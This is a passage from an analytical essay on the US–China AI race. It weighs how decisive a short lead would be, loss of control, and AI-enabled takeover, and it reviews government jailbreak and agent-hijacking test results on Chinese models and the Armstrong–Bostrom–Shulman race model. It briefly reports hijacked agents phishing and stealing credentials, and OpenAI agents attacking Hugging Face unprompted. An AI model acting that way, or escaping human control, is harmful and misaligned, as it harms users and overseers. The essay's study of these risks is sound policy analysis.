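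Caution might also delay automated repression. Leaders who distrusted AI would hesitate to arm it, or to dismiss the human police who could stop it if it failed. Citizens would keep some of the protection that comes from human enforcers who can refuse an order, but only until the leaders trusted their systems.

The national version of the argument concerns only American security, so it depends little on Anthropic's evidence about repression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a rival with a decisive advantage would gravely threaten American security even if it didn't spread tyranny.

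The moral version also requires showing that a Chinese lead would spread repression. Ding takes AI surveillance seriously, but he called it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He compared it to the earlier belief that the internet would make countries democratic, which did not happen in China, Russia or Iran. He also doubted that Chinese technology would make governments authoritarian if they were not already. This is a good objection to the claim that exports would spread repression, but it does not answer the fear of conquest, since a conquered country does not choose its technology.

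### Would a lead of months be decisive?

The fear of conquest depends on how much power a lead in AI gives a country. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). ChinaTalk estimates that the best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind the best American ones, so the question is whether a lead of months could be enough to dominate a rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about this depend partly on how easily a rival could steal the leader's models. They describe a five-level cybersecurity scale on which the top level means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to four. A rival with the skill and computing power to use a stolen model could erase a lead of months almost immediately. It could also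 keep copying proven methods, as Chinese labs already do.

If stealing and copying failed, a government that expected to be dominated could sabotage the leader's data centers or even attack them with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, because companies might greatly improve their security and governments might not dare to attack.

Military adoption could also be slow. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding pointed out that Anthropic's source was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. In his own research, he found that electricity took decades to transform militaries, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubted that China would be unusually quick to adopt AI, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing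 at half the American rate. According to Lawfare, new weapons in arms races have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them.

The main reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can improve itself. Anthropic argued that a country with more chips can run more experiments to find better algorithms, and that this advantage will compound as AI systems do more of the research. A reader of ChinAI complained that Ding's post did not take seriously the possibility of massive improvement in a short time. Ding had offered one piece of evidence against it, which was that OpenAI had three engineers build a software product without writing any code by hand, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. They also had to redesign their jobs, and Ding expected an army or an economy to need far longer for such changes.

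OpenAI's experiment is weak evidence of how long these problems will last, because better AI might fix its own mistakes. By September, Amodei thought self-improvement was already speeding up AI progress. But faster AI research does not immediately produce drones or factories. Aschenbrenner allowed up to a decade for his industrial explosion, and throughout that time the leader would have to protect its advantage from rivals who could steal its models or attack its data centers.

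Cyberattacks may be the exception, since they do not need new factories. Amodei also includes them in his answer to the objection that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind. He worried that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also let a country take over others through surveillance and propaganda, without any attack clear enough to justify a nuclear response.

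Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, but see this as a reason not to race. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons might prepare to use them at shorter notice, and a race would leave less time to negotiate or calm a crisis. Their argument seems right if neither country gets far ahead. If one was going to fall far behind anyway, Amodei's worry would matter more.

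If a six-month lead in AI would not let the United States dominate China, it would not let China dominate the United States either. The possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself is a reason to avoid falling far behind, since a small gap could become a large one. It is a much weaker reason for the country in the lead to hurry, unless it would otherwise lose that lead.

### Would the AI stay obedient?

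A country could use rapidly improving AI to dominate the world only if it controlled that AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid self-improvement would make control harder. This gives some support to Bauschard's complaint that Amodei takes obedient AI for granted when he discusses China.

An authoritarian government could become much harder to overthrow by using AI that is nowhere near powerful enough to escape human control. The surveillance systems in Xinjiang sort people into lists, and the PLA's drones need only follow their operators' orders. Somewhat better versions of both could be enough. Even a one in three chance that very powerful AI would obey the Party would be worth trying to prevent, especially since the other outcomes would not be reassuring either.

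This answer creates a problem for racing advocates, however. If AI is more powerful and improves faster, it is more plausible that the leader could dominate every rival, but less certain that the leader would control the AI. More modest AI is more likely to obey, but a lead of months is then probably worth much less. The fear of authoritarian control is most convincing when it concerns a government using modest AI against its own citizens, which an American lead in building models would do little to prevent.

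### Who would control an American lead

Even obedient American AI could be misused. In January, Amodei ranked the groups he worried might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, and finally AI companies, including his own. In a democracy, soldiers and intelligence officers can refuse to be used against their fellow citizens, but he worried that a leader might get around them with AI tools that need few people to operate. One person or a handful might be able to run a drone army, for example.

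Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 work by Davidson and colleagues on the possibility that a small group could use AI to take over. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company as two major risks from AI. The Fox News article describes a more gradual danger, in which thousands of small decisions made for the sake of speed replace human judgment and constitutional limits.

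A group that took power this way would have to trust its AI, since it would have few people left to check the AI. A human takeover might therefore increase the danger of losing control of AI.

Racing could make a takeover easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that countries in a race have a reason to keep research secret from rivals, and that this secrecy also makes it harder for the public to hold developers accountable. A government in a hurry would also be less patient with the courts and legislatures that might limit how it used AI.

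Amodei replies that democracies should arm themselves with AI carefully, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He wants them to use it for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he thinks autonomous weapons might need direct oversight from outside the executive branch. These limits are only proposals, and Amodei concedes that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding. He also thinks the American government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could then transcribe and analyze them.

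A simpler reply is that an American lead only has to be better than a Chinese one. The Party already runs a surveillance state without independent courts or competitive elections, while an American tyranny is only a possibility. This is a strong reply if racing does not make that possibility much more likely. The earlier model's invented figures illustrate this if v is 0.4, Chinese AI is safe, and an American tyranny would be as bad as Chinese rule. Racing would then remain the better choice until such a tyranny was about 83 percent likely whether or not America raced. But if the tyranny could happen only if America raced, a 25 percent chance of it would be enough to make pacing better. Advocates therefore need to show that racing would not weaken American institutions, which is harder than showing that America is freer than China.

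This matters even to someone who cares only about Americans, because Americans would gain little from avoiding domination by the Party if a small group at home dominated them instead.

### Speed, denial and defense

The fear of authoritarian AI may justify trying to keep the Party from having the best systems, but doing so does not necessarily require building American ones faster. In a January 2025 op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal*, Amodei (2025) and a co-author asked for "proactive development efforts" and strong export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how this combination became American policy. In 2021 and 2022, concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China, and the United States began to support its own companies' pursuit of AGI while trying to slow China down.

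Anthropic has since put more emphasis on slowing China. Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's first proposed defense against AI-enabled autocracy was to stop selling the Party chips, chipmaking tools and data centers. He also wanted to give democracies' armed forces and intelligence services better AI, and to build an international taboo against the worst uses of AI. In its May paper, Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, action against Chinese labs that copy American models and more exports of American AI. None of these measures requires an American company to train its next model sooner.

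Denying China chips is also more useful against repression within the country than moving faster on AI. A better American model doesn't make Chinese surveillance less effective, while a shortage of chips might limit how much surveillance the Party can run. But the surveillance systems in Xinjiang predate today's best models, so even very strict chip controls would not end repression there.

Speed has some defensive value. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, after getting access to the Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Getting such a model before attackers do gives defenders time to repair their software, even if the lead is short and nobody could use it to dominate the world. This is probably the best argument for staying ahead by months. It supports giving defenders early access to the best models, which does not require releasing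 them to everyone quickly.

The case for speed also depends on whether China could overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. Vagle argued in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (October 2026) that people who fear this misread Beijing's capabilities. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that competition with China is real but questions whether the United States must both accelerate as much as possible and deny China as much as possible. Someone who fears a world run by the Communist Party has good reason to oppose a slowdown that would let Chinese labs get far ahead, but much less reason to oppose one that would leave American labs in front.

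## Whether Chinese developers take risks that American ones avoid

Only one premise in the case for racing clearly depends on Chinese indifference to the risk: that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous because Chinese developers are less careful. As the earlier model illustrated, this premise matters most to people who care little which country leads.

Anthropic claimed in its May 2026 paper that Chinese developers take risks that American ones avoid. The company competes with Chinese labs and asks Washington to restrict them, so its evidence is worth checking against the original tests and newer ones.

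### How Chinese models respond to malicious requests

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training. Anthropic cited figures from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

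NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

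TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The results leave out any extra filters on DeepSeek's online service. This is the right way to test the risk from criminals who download the model, but it shows less about how carefully DeepSeek protects its own service. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government had a political interest in them, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to attribute to presentation.

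Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. The testers gave it 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with that jailbreak. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, and it withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones.

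GLM-5.2 did much worse when the request was not openly malicious. In 10 tasks, CAISI asked it to build working exploits for software vulnerabilities, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The biology test scored whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. CAISI also tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese ones without added filters, because someone who downloads a model can run it without them.

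Moonshot, another Chinese company, makes the Kimi models. Anthropic cited an independent assessment from April 2026 which found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic did not give the rates. Three months later, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested K2.5's successor, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

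The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in one of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes called their results preliminary. Kimi K3 has weak safeguards, but it is less dangerous than the best American models would be without theirs.

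All of these tests concern people misusing AI, which could cause a catastrophe if a model gave real help with a biological weapon. They provide little evidence about loss of control. A model that helps any criminal who asks is still doing what its user wants, and a hijacked agent works against its user, but on another person's instructions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, and a jailbreak test is not designed to catch that.

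Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise focused on AI safety, has tried to measure loss of control more directly. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced a platform that tracks 15 developers worldwide on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In the platform's first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, the GPT and Claude models had stable, low risk scores, while those of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell. By May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Since the platform covers developers in both countries, the stagnation is a concern for the whole industry and does not show that American labs have solved a problem that Chinese labs neglect.

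### What Chinese labs publish and release

Anthropic counted only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs that had published any safety results, and noted that none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The gap remained in 2026, when CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

Some testing does happen out of public view. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese state, tests Chinese models with help from an industry alliance. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from three companies, and its tests have found serious risks. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that most of the reported results are anonymous. A lab's silence is therefore weak evidence that its models are untested. The anonymity also prevents customers and foreign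 governments from telling which companies did badly.

American companies also differ a good deal from one another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a periodic grading of AI companies by outside reviewers, found that Meta's safety framework set its trigger for protective measures too high and that xAI's did not explain what the company would do if a model crossed a threshold. It described external reviews of the companies' models as "far from independent". The institute credited Z.ai and xAI with sharing more about how they assess risk, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. Anthropic differs much more clearly from a typical Chinese lab than xAI does from Z.ai.

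Chinese organizations have also written frameworks for catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI set "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The lab applied them in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found no model over a red line. This is real testing, but it was done by a research laboratory, not a company deciding whether to hold back its own product.

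Three Z.ai staff members helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that anyone can download. A developer can't withdraw such a model or see how people use it, and others can strip out its safeguards, so the framework recommends acting on warning signs earlier than for a closed model. It leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release makes worse, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. The framework shows that people at Z.ai understand the danger of misuse. It would become evidence of careful conduct if the company delayed or withheld a model because of it.

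Open release is the most consequential difference in conduct. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security counted at least seven Chinese developers that released systems with formidable capabilities as open weights. The jailbreak results matter less for these models, since a skilled user can remove the refusals. American companies also release open weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they mostly keep their best models closed. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot went ahead with its planned release of Kimi K3's weights after the two governments had published their findings.

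Developers can have good reasons, not just carelessness, for releasing models openly. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, and defenders can run it on their own computers to find vulnerabilities. Tse and colleagues add that only well-resourced attackers can easily run and modify the very largest models. But a developer that accepted these arguments could still test a model properly before releasing it. Concordia AI has since reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and efforts at Kimi to curb cyber offense, so at least two of the companies may be changing their practice.

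### Whether Chinese leaders believe in the risk

None of those tests can show what Chinese leaders believe, but their statements make it unlikely that they don't believe in the risk at all. Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that day, later warned of loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. In July 2026 Xi went further and said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

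Official documents have also become more specific. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which lists AI risks and measures against them. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reported that this version added a principle on preventing loss of control and referred to humanity's long-term survival. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the project. Concordia AI reported that the regulator flagged loss-of-control risks again in September 2026, and that the committee then published version 3.0.

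The Center for American Progress cites the researcher Zilan Qian's observation that people in China define "loss of control" in many ways. A Party official might mean AI that ignores human commands, AI that spreads forbidden content, or foreign technology that China can't manage. References to human survival are harder to read as only about censorship, although leaders don't always act on what their committees write.

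Expecting the danger to be distant is another way of discounting it. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That is partial disbelief, which an accident in America or China might change. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese officials had put AI safety up for discussion but "haven't made up their mind". He was describing their views before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. His description fits the public record better than either confident disbelief or deep alarm.

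The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably fears uncontrollable AI but expects it to come from an American lab rushing out a new model, since the Party believes it can manage its own labs. If so, Beijing shares the assumption behind the American case for racing, that the other country's developers are the reckless ones. That fear would lead Chinese officials to take an interest in American AI safety without asking much more of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

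### How much weight Beijing gives it

Beijing's requirements for companies are better evidence of how much it cares about AI risk than its speeches, and so far it has required little about catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment notes that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, though it may preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The regulator has not rushed to issue new binding rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and academic debate about governance seems to have had limited influence on policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new binding duties for developers.

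Enforcement has focused on other problems. A campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026 concentrated on deepfakes, fraud and disinformation, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people in Chinese industry as mainly occupied with American chip restrictions, registering models with the government, and content rules.

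Beijing also allowed companies to release their strongest models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* argues that officials must have found the risk tolerable when companies published the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, and that they also saw benefits in people around the world building on Chinese technology. This is some evidence that officials give misuse less weight than influence abroad. But they could reasonably have thought that models well behind the American frontier added little danger.

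The Chinese government has taken some practical steps on AI safety. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the launch as part of a shift toward more concrete discussion of catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the main standards body later created a working group on AI safety and that a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark. These bodies cost money to staff and could eventually impose requirements on companies, but they have not yet made any Chinese lab give up a release.

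Judged by its binding rules, Washington also gives catastrophic risk little weight. Chinese experts quoted by Geopolitechs ask why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it lacks a basic federal framework for regulating AI. The administration set up a licensing system for American frontier models in 2026, but the Center for American Progress describes it as secret and nominally voluntary. Weak binding rules are therefore poor evidence of an attitude peculiar to Chinese leaders, though the comparison does not show that Beijing is careful.

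Weak safeguards at DeepSeek and a permissive policy on open models are not evidence for Bessent's claim in September that "the Chinese won't pause". A government that neglects jailbreaks could still accept a limit on training if its rival accepted it too.

### Would careless practice last at the frontier?

Of the four meanings of indifference, the evidence best supports careless practice by developers, mainly in guarding against misuse and in publishing results. Even that evidence is thin, because American testers examined models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which are not a representative sample of Chinese AI. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among Commerce Department leaders then held up the results for months. The evidence also comes from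 labs that are now followers, while the racing argument is about a future in which a Chinese lab leads.

Several likely causes of this carelessness would weaken if a lab took the lead. Z.ai earned $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI, which leaves little for safety staff after the cost of training models. A leading lab would probably have more money and computing power. It would also have less reason to release its best model openly, because open release helps a follower win users, whereas a leader can charge for access. Anthropic itself thought Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models private. The owner of a private model can put it behind filters and cut off customers who misuse it.

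Chinese companies also respond to what their government demands. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. Some of that may come from the Chinese text they were trained on, but the companies also take the government's content rules seriously. If Beijing treated help with biological weapons as seriously as forbidden political content, companies whose models now give such help would have a strong reason to prevent it. GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks suggests that at least one of them has much of the skill needed to do so.

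Company leaders may also be giving safety more weight. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have recently emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment when speaking about AGI. Companies that still trail can easily say this, because they have not yet had to choose between safety and keeping a lead.

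Reaching the frontier would also make it harder for Chinese labs to anticipate risks. They now see dangerous capabilities appear in American models months before their own models have them, and they can learn from American accidents and published safety research. A Chinese lab that took the lead would lose that warning and need to find new dangers itself, and Chinese labs have published little evidence that they can.

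The Chinese lab that got to the front might also be the one that cut the most corners, a possibility close to the one Aschenbrenner raised. So far, skipping safety work does not seem to have been enough to catch up. Chinese labs are still months behind despite lighter testing, and Anthropic blames their shortage of chips for the gap. If American companies slowed down a great deal, a few months saved on testing could matter more.

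Chinese and American practice on misuse does differ, but the gap would probably narrow if a Chinese lab led. The premise most needs support on loss of control, where no published test shows that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones. A 94 percent compliance rate alone therefore doesn't justify racing to someone who would accept a Chinese lead if it were equally safe. That person would need evidence that Chinese labs are worse at keeping control of their own most capable systems. Joint tests like the one on Kimi K3 might provide it if the institutes extended them beyond cyberattacks.

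## Why a Chinese leadership that fears catastrophe might still race

Better tests could show how careful Chinese labs are, but not whether Beijing would slow down if the United States did. Advocates of racing rely on the claim that it would not. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his September proposal was that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

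Both men, like Aschenbrenner before them, were predicting what China would do, so showing that Beijing is worried does not refute them. China's current speed is not good evidence for them either, because American labs have also been moving quickly and nobody has yet seen how Beijing would respond if America held back.

### Why fear might not slow Beijing down

Chinese leaders who fear an AI catastrophe might still race if they fear falling behind more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the prospect of one country dominating the world through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. A country that fell behind might fear for its nuclear deterrent, as Amodei did. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist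 James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect the deterrent even against a superintelligence. Chinese leaders who were unconvinced by Fearon could still think slowing down was the greater danger.

Suppose Chinese leaders thought racing added 5 percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe, and holding back while America raced added 40 points to the chance of American domination. They would hold back only if they thought the catastrophe was more than eight times as bad as American domination. Many people would say human extinction is far more than eight times as bad, but leaders who cared mostly about the Party's survival might not.

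An American slowdown should ease this fear, but only if Beijing could tell it was happening. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. An American company could release models less often while still improving them in private. Washington's licensing system for frontier models is secret, so Beijing could not use it to check. Spies might report that one lab had slowed down, but they could not rule out a project they had missed.

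Chinese leaders might also think AI is dangerous but that they can manage the danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). An official who trusts such a system would respond to a frightening accident by supervising companies more closely, and might see no need to slow them down. That trust is partly disbelief in the risk, since the official doubts that the worst will happen in China. But one sentence from a security official is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks.

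Being behind also makes slowing down less useful to China. Its labs get early warning from American mistakes, and Chinese caution can't prevent a global catastrophe caused by an American system. The earlier expected-value model can illustrate this from Beijing's side. Suppose America races, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it leads. China has a 10 percent chance of leading if it races and a 2 percent chance if it slows down alone. If China does lead, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it raced and 5 percent if it slowed down. With these invented figures, racing is better for Beijing unless it values a safe American-led world at least 99 percent as much as a safe Chinese-led one.

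That calculation assumes that only the leader can cause a catastrophe. If a lab six months behind could cause one too, Chinese caution would do more to reduce the risk. The calculation is also better at explaining why China does not slow down now than at predicting what it would do if America slowed. Chinese labs would then approach the frontier, lose the early warning they get from trailing American labs, and face more danger from their own systems.

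Finally, the leaders might want to slow down but have trouble making others do so. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's approach as spreading cheap, open models that are nearly as good as the best. Companies that win customers this way would suffer if their models fell further behind. Local officials who want investment and jobs would also have reason to protect the AI companies and data centers in their areas. Beijing could overrule both, since Chinese AI companies already obey strict rules on political content. But writing and enforcing new limits would take time, and until then Americans would see a China that was not slowing down.

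### Racing to the precipice

Competition can produce the same result without these features of Chinese politics. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that all know how dangerous the technology is.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

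A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value 1 − e is the same as v in the earlier expected-value model, the worth of a safe world that the rival leads.

The larger μ is, the more capability matters. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners gains them little, but when it is small, a team can win by taking more risk than the others.

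Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all the teams are equally safe and one lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
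- It wins 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en)

and if this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Both teams know this and neither wants it, but a team that took more care on its own would be more likely to lose.

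Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases where the teams know more. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins and sets s at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In both cases, s is capped at 1. The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams.

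| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger falls as enmity falls and as capability matters more relative to skimping on safety. It is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because teams that learn they are weak, or that a rival is close, have a reason to gamble. More teams usually make things worse. When a rival's victory is as bad as disaster (e = 1), capability and skimping on safety matter equally (μ = 1), and teams have no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from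 50 percent to 80 percent. This matters for the United States and China because each has several leading labs.

These disasters can happen even when no one is indifferent to the risk. At e = 0.6, which matches the v of 0.4 in the earlier example, and μ = 1, two fully informed teams that both dread a disaster still have one 48 percent of the time.

Indifference would make the race much more dangerous, though. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same view of the risk, but their model can also be solved for two teams when only one believes in the risk. In the no-information case, the team that does not believe in it sees no danger in cutting corners and chooses s = 0. The other team's best reply is s = μ/3, for μ up to 3. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the careful team lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 93 percent. Most of the increase comes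 from the careless team, which wins seven times out of nine. A careful team therefore takes more risks against a careless team than against another careful one, but it does not abandon safety, because winning with an AI that fails is worth nothing to it.

The model is deliberately simple: the teams choose once, cannot negotiate, and gain as much speed from a unit of recklessness as from a unit of skill. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that others could refine it by giving teams different enmities, making their information uncertain or letting the race unfold over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it, along with several later works including a 2024 one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, for the claim that racers give up some safety to go faster. The model supports that claim, but its percentages don't estimate the danger from real labs, because nobody has measured e or μ for the United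 States and China.

### How Beijing answered Amodei

Beijing responded within two days to the proposal in Amodei's essay of September 12. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interest. The ministry had said something similar in June, when the spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a new challenge for humanity to face together and said it should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July Xi had asked for a global effort on AI governance and complained about the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

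*Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to the Party's official newspaper, was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026), the editorial argued that Amodei wants to "strangle" China's development first, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. It cited three measures as evidence: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, action against Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models, and tighter security against the theft of model weights.

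The next day, Global Times attributed Amodei's claims to commercial interests and quoted an expert who called them "groundless" (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Two days later, Qi reported in the same newspaper that Chinese experts saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused, and believed both camps wanted to contain China.

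These answers show little disbelief in the risk. The *Global Times* editorial said that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", an argument that only works if losing control is possible. *China Daily*, the Party's English-language newspaper, also rejected Amodei's plan, but it wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Still, an editorial writer can easily mention a risk that helps the argument, and nobody in these responses offered to slow any Chinese lab down.

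Amodei's essay gave Beijing some grounds for its distrust. He asked for tighter chip controls and wanted the United States to slow down without losing its lead, so his plan would leave China behind if it succeeded. Days before he published the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China's Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. A government terrified of AI could still refuse to join a slowdown that seemed designed to keep it second.

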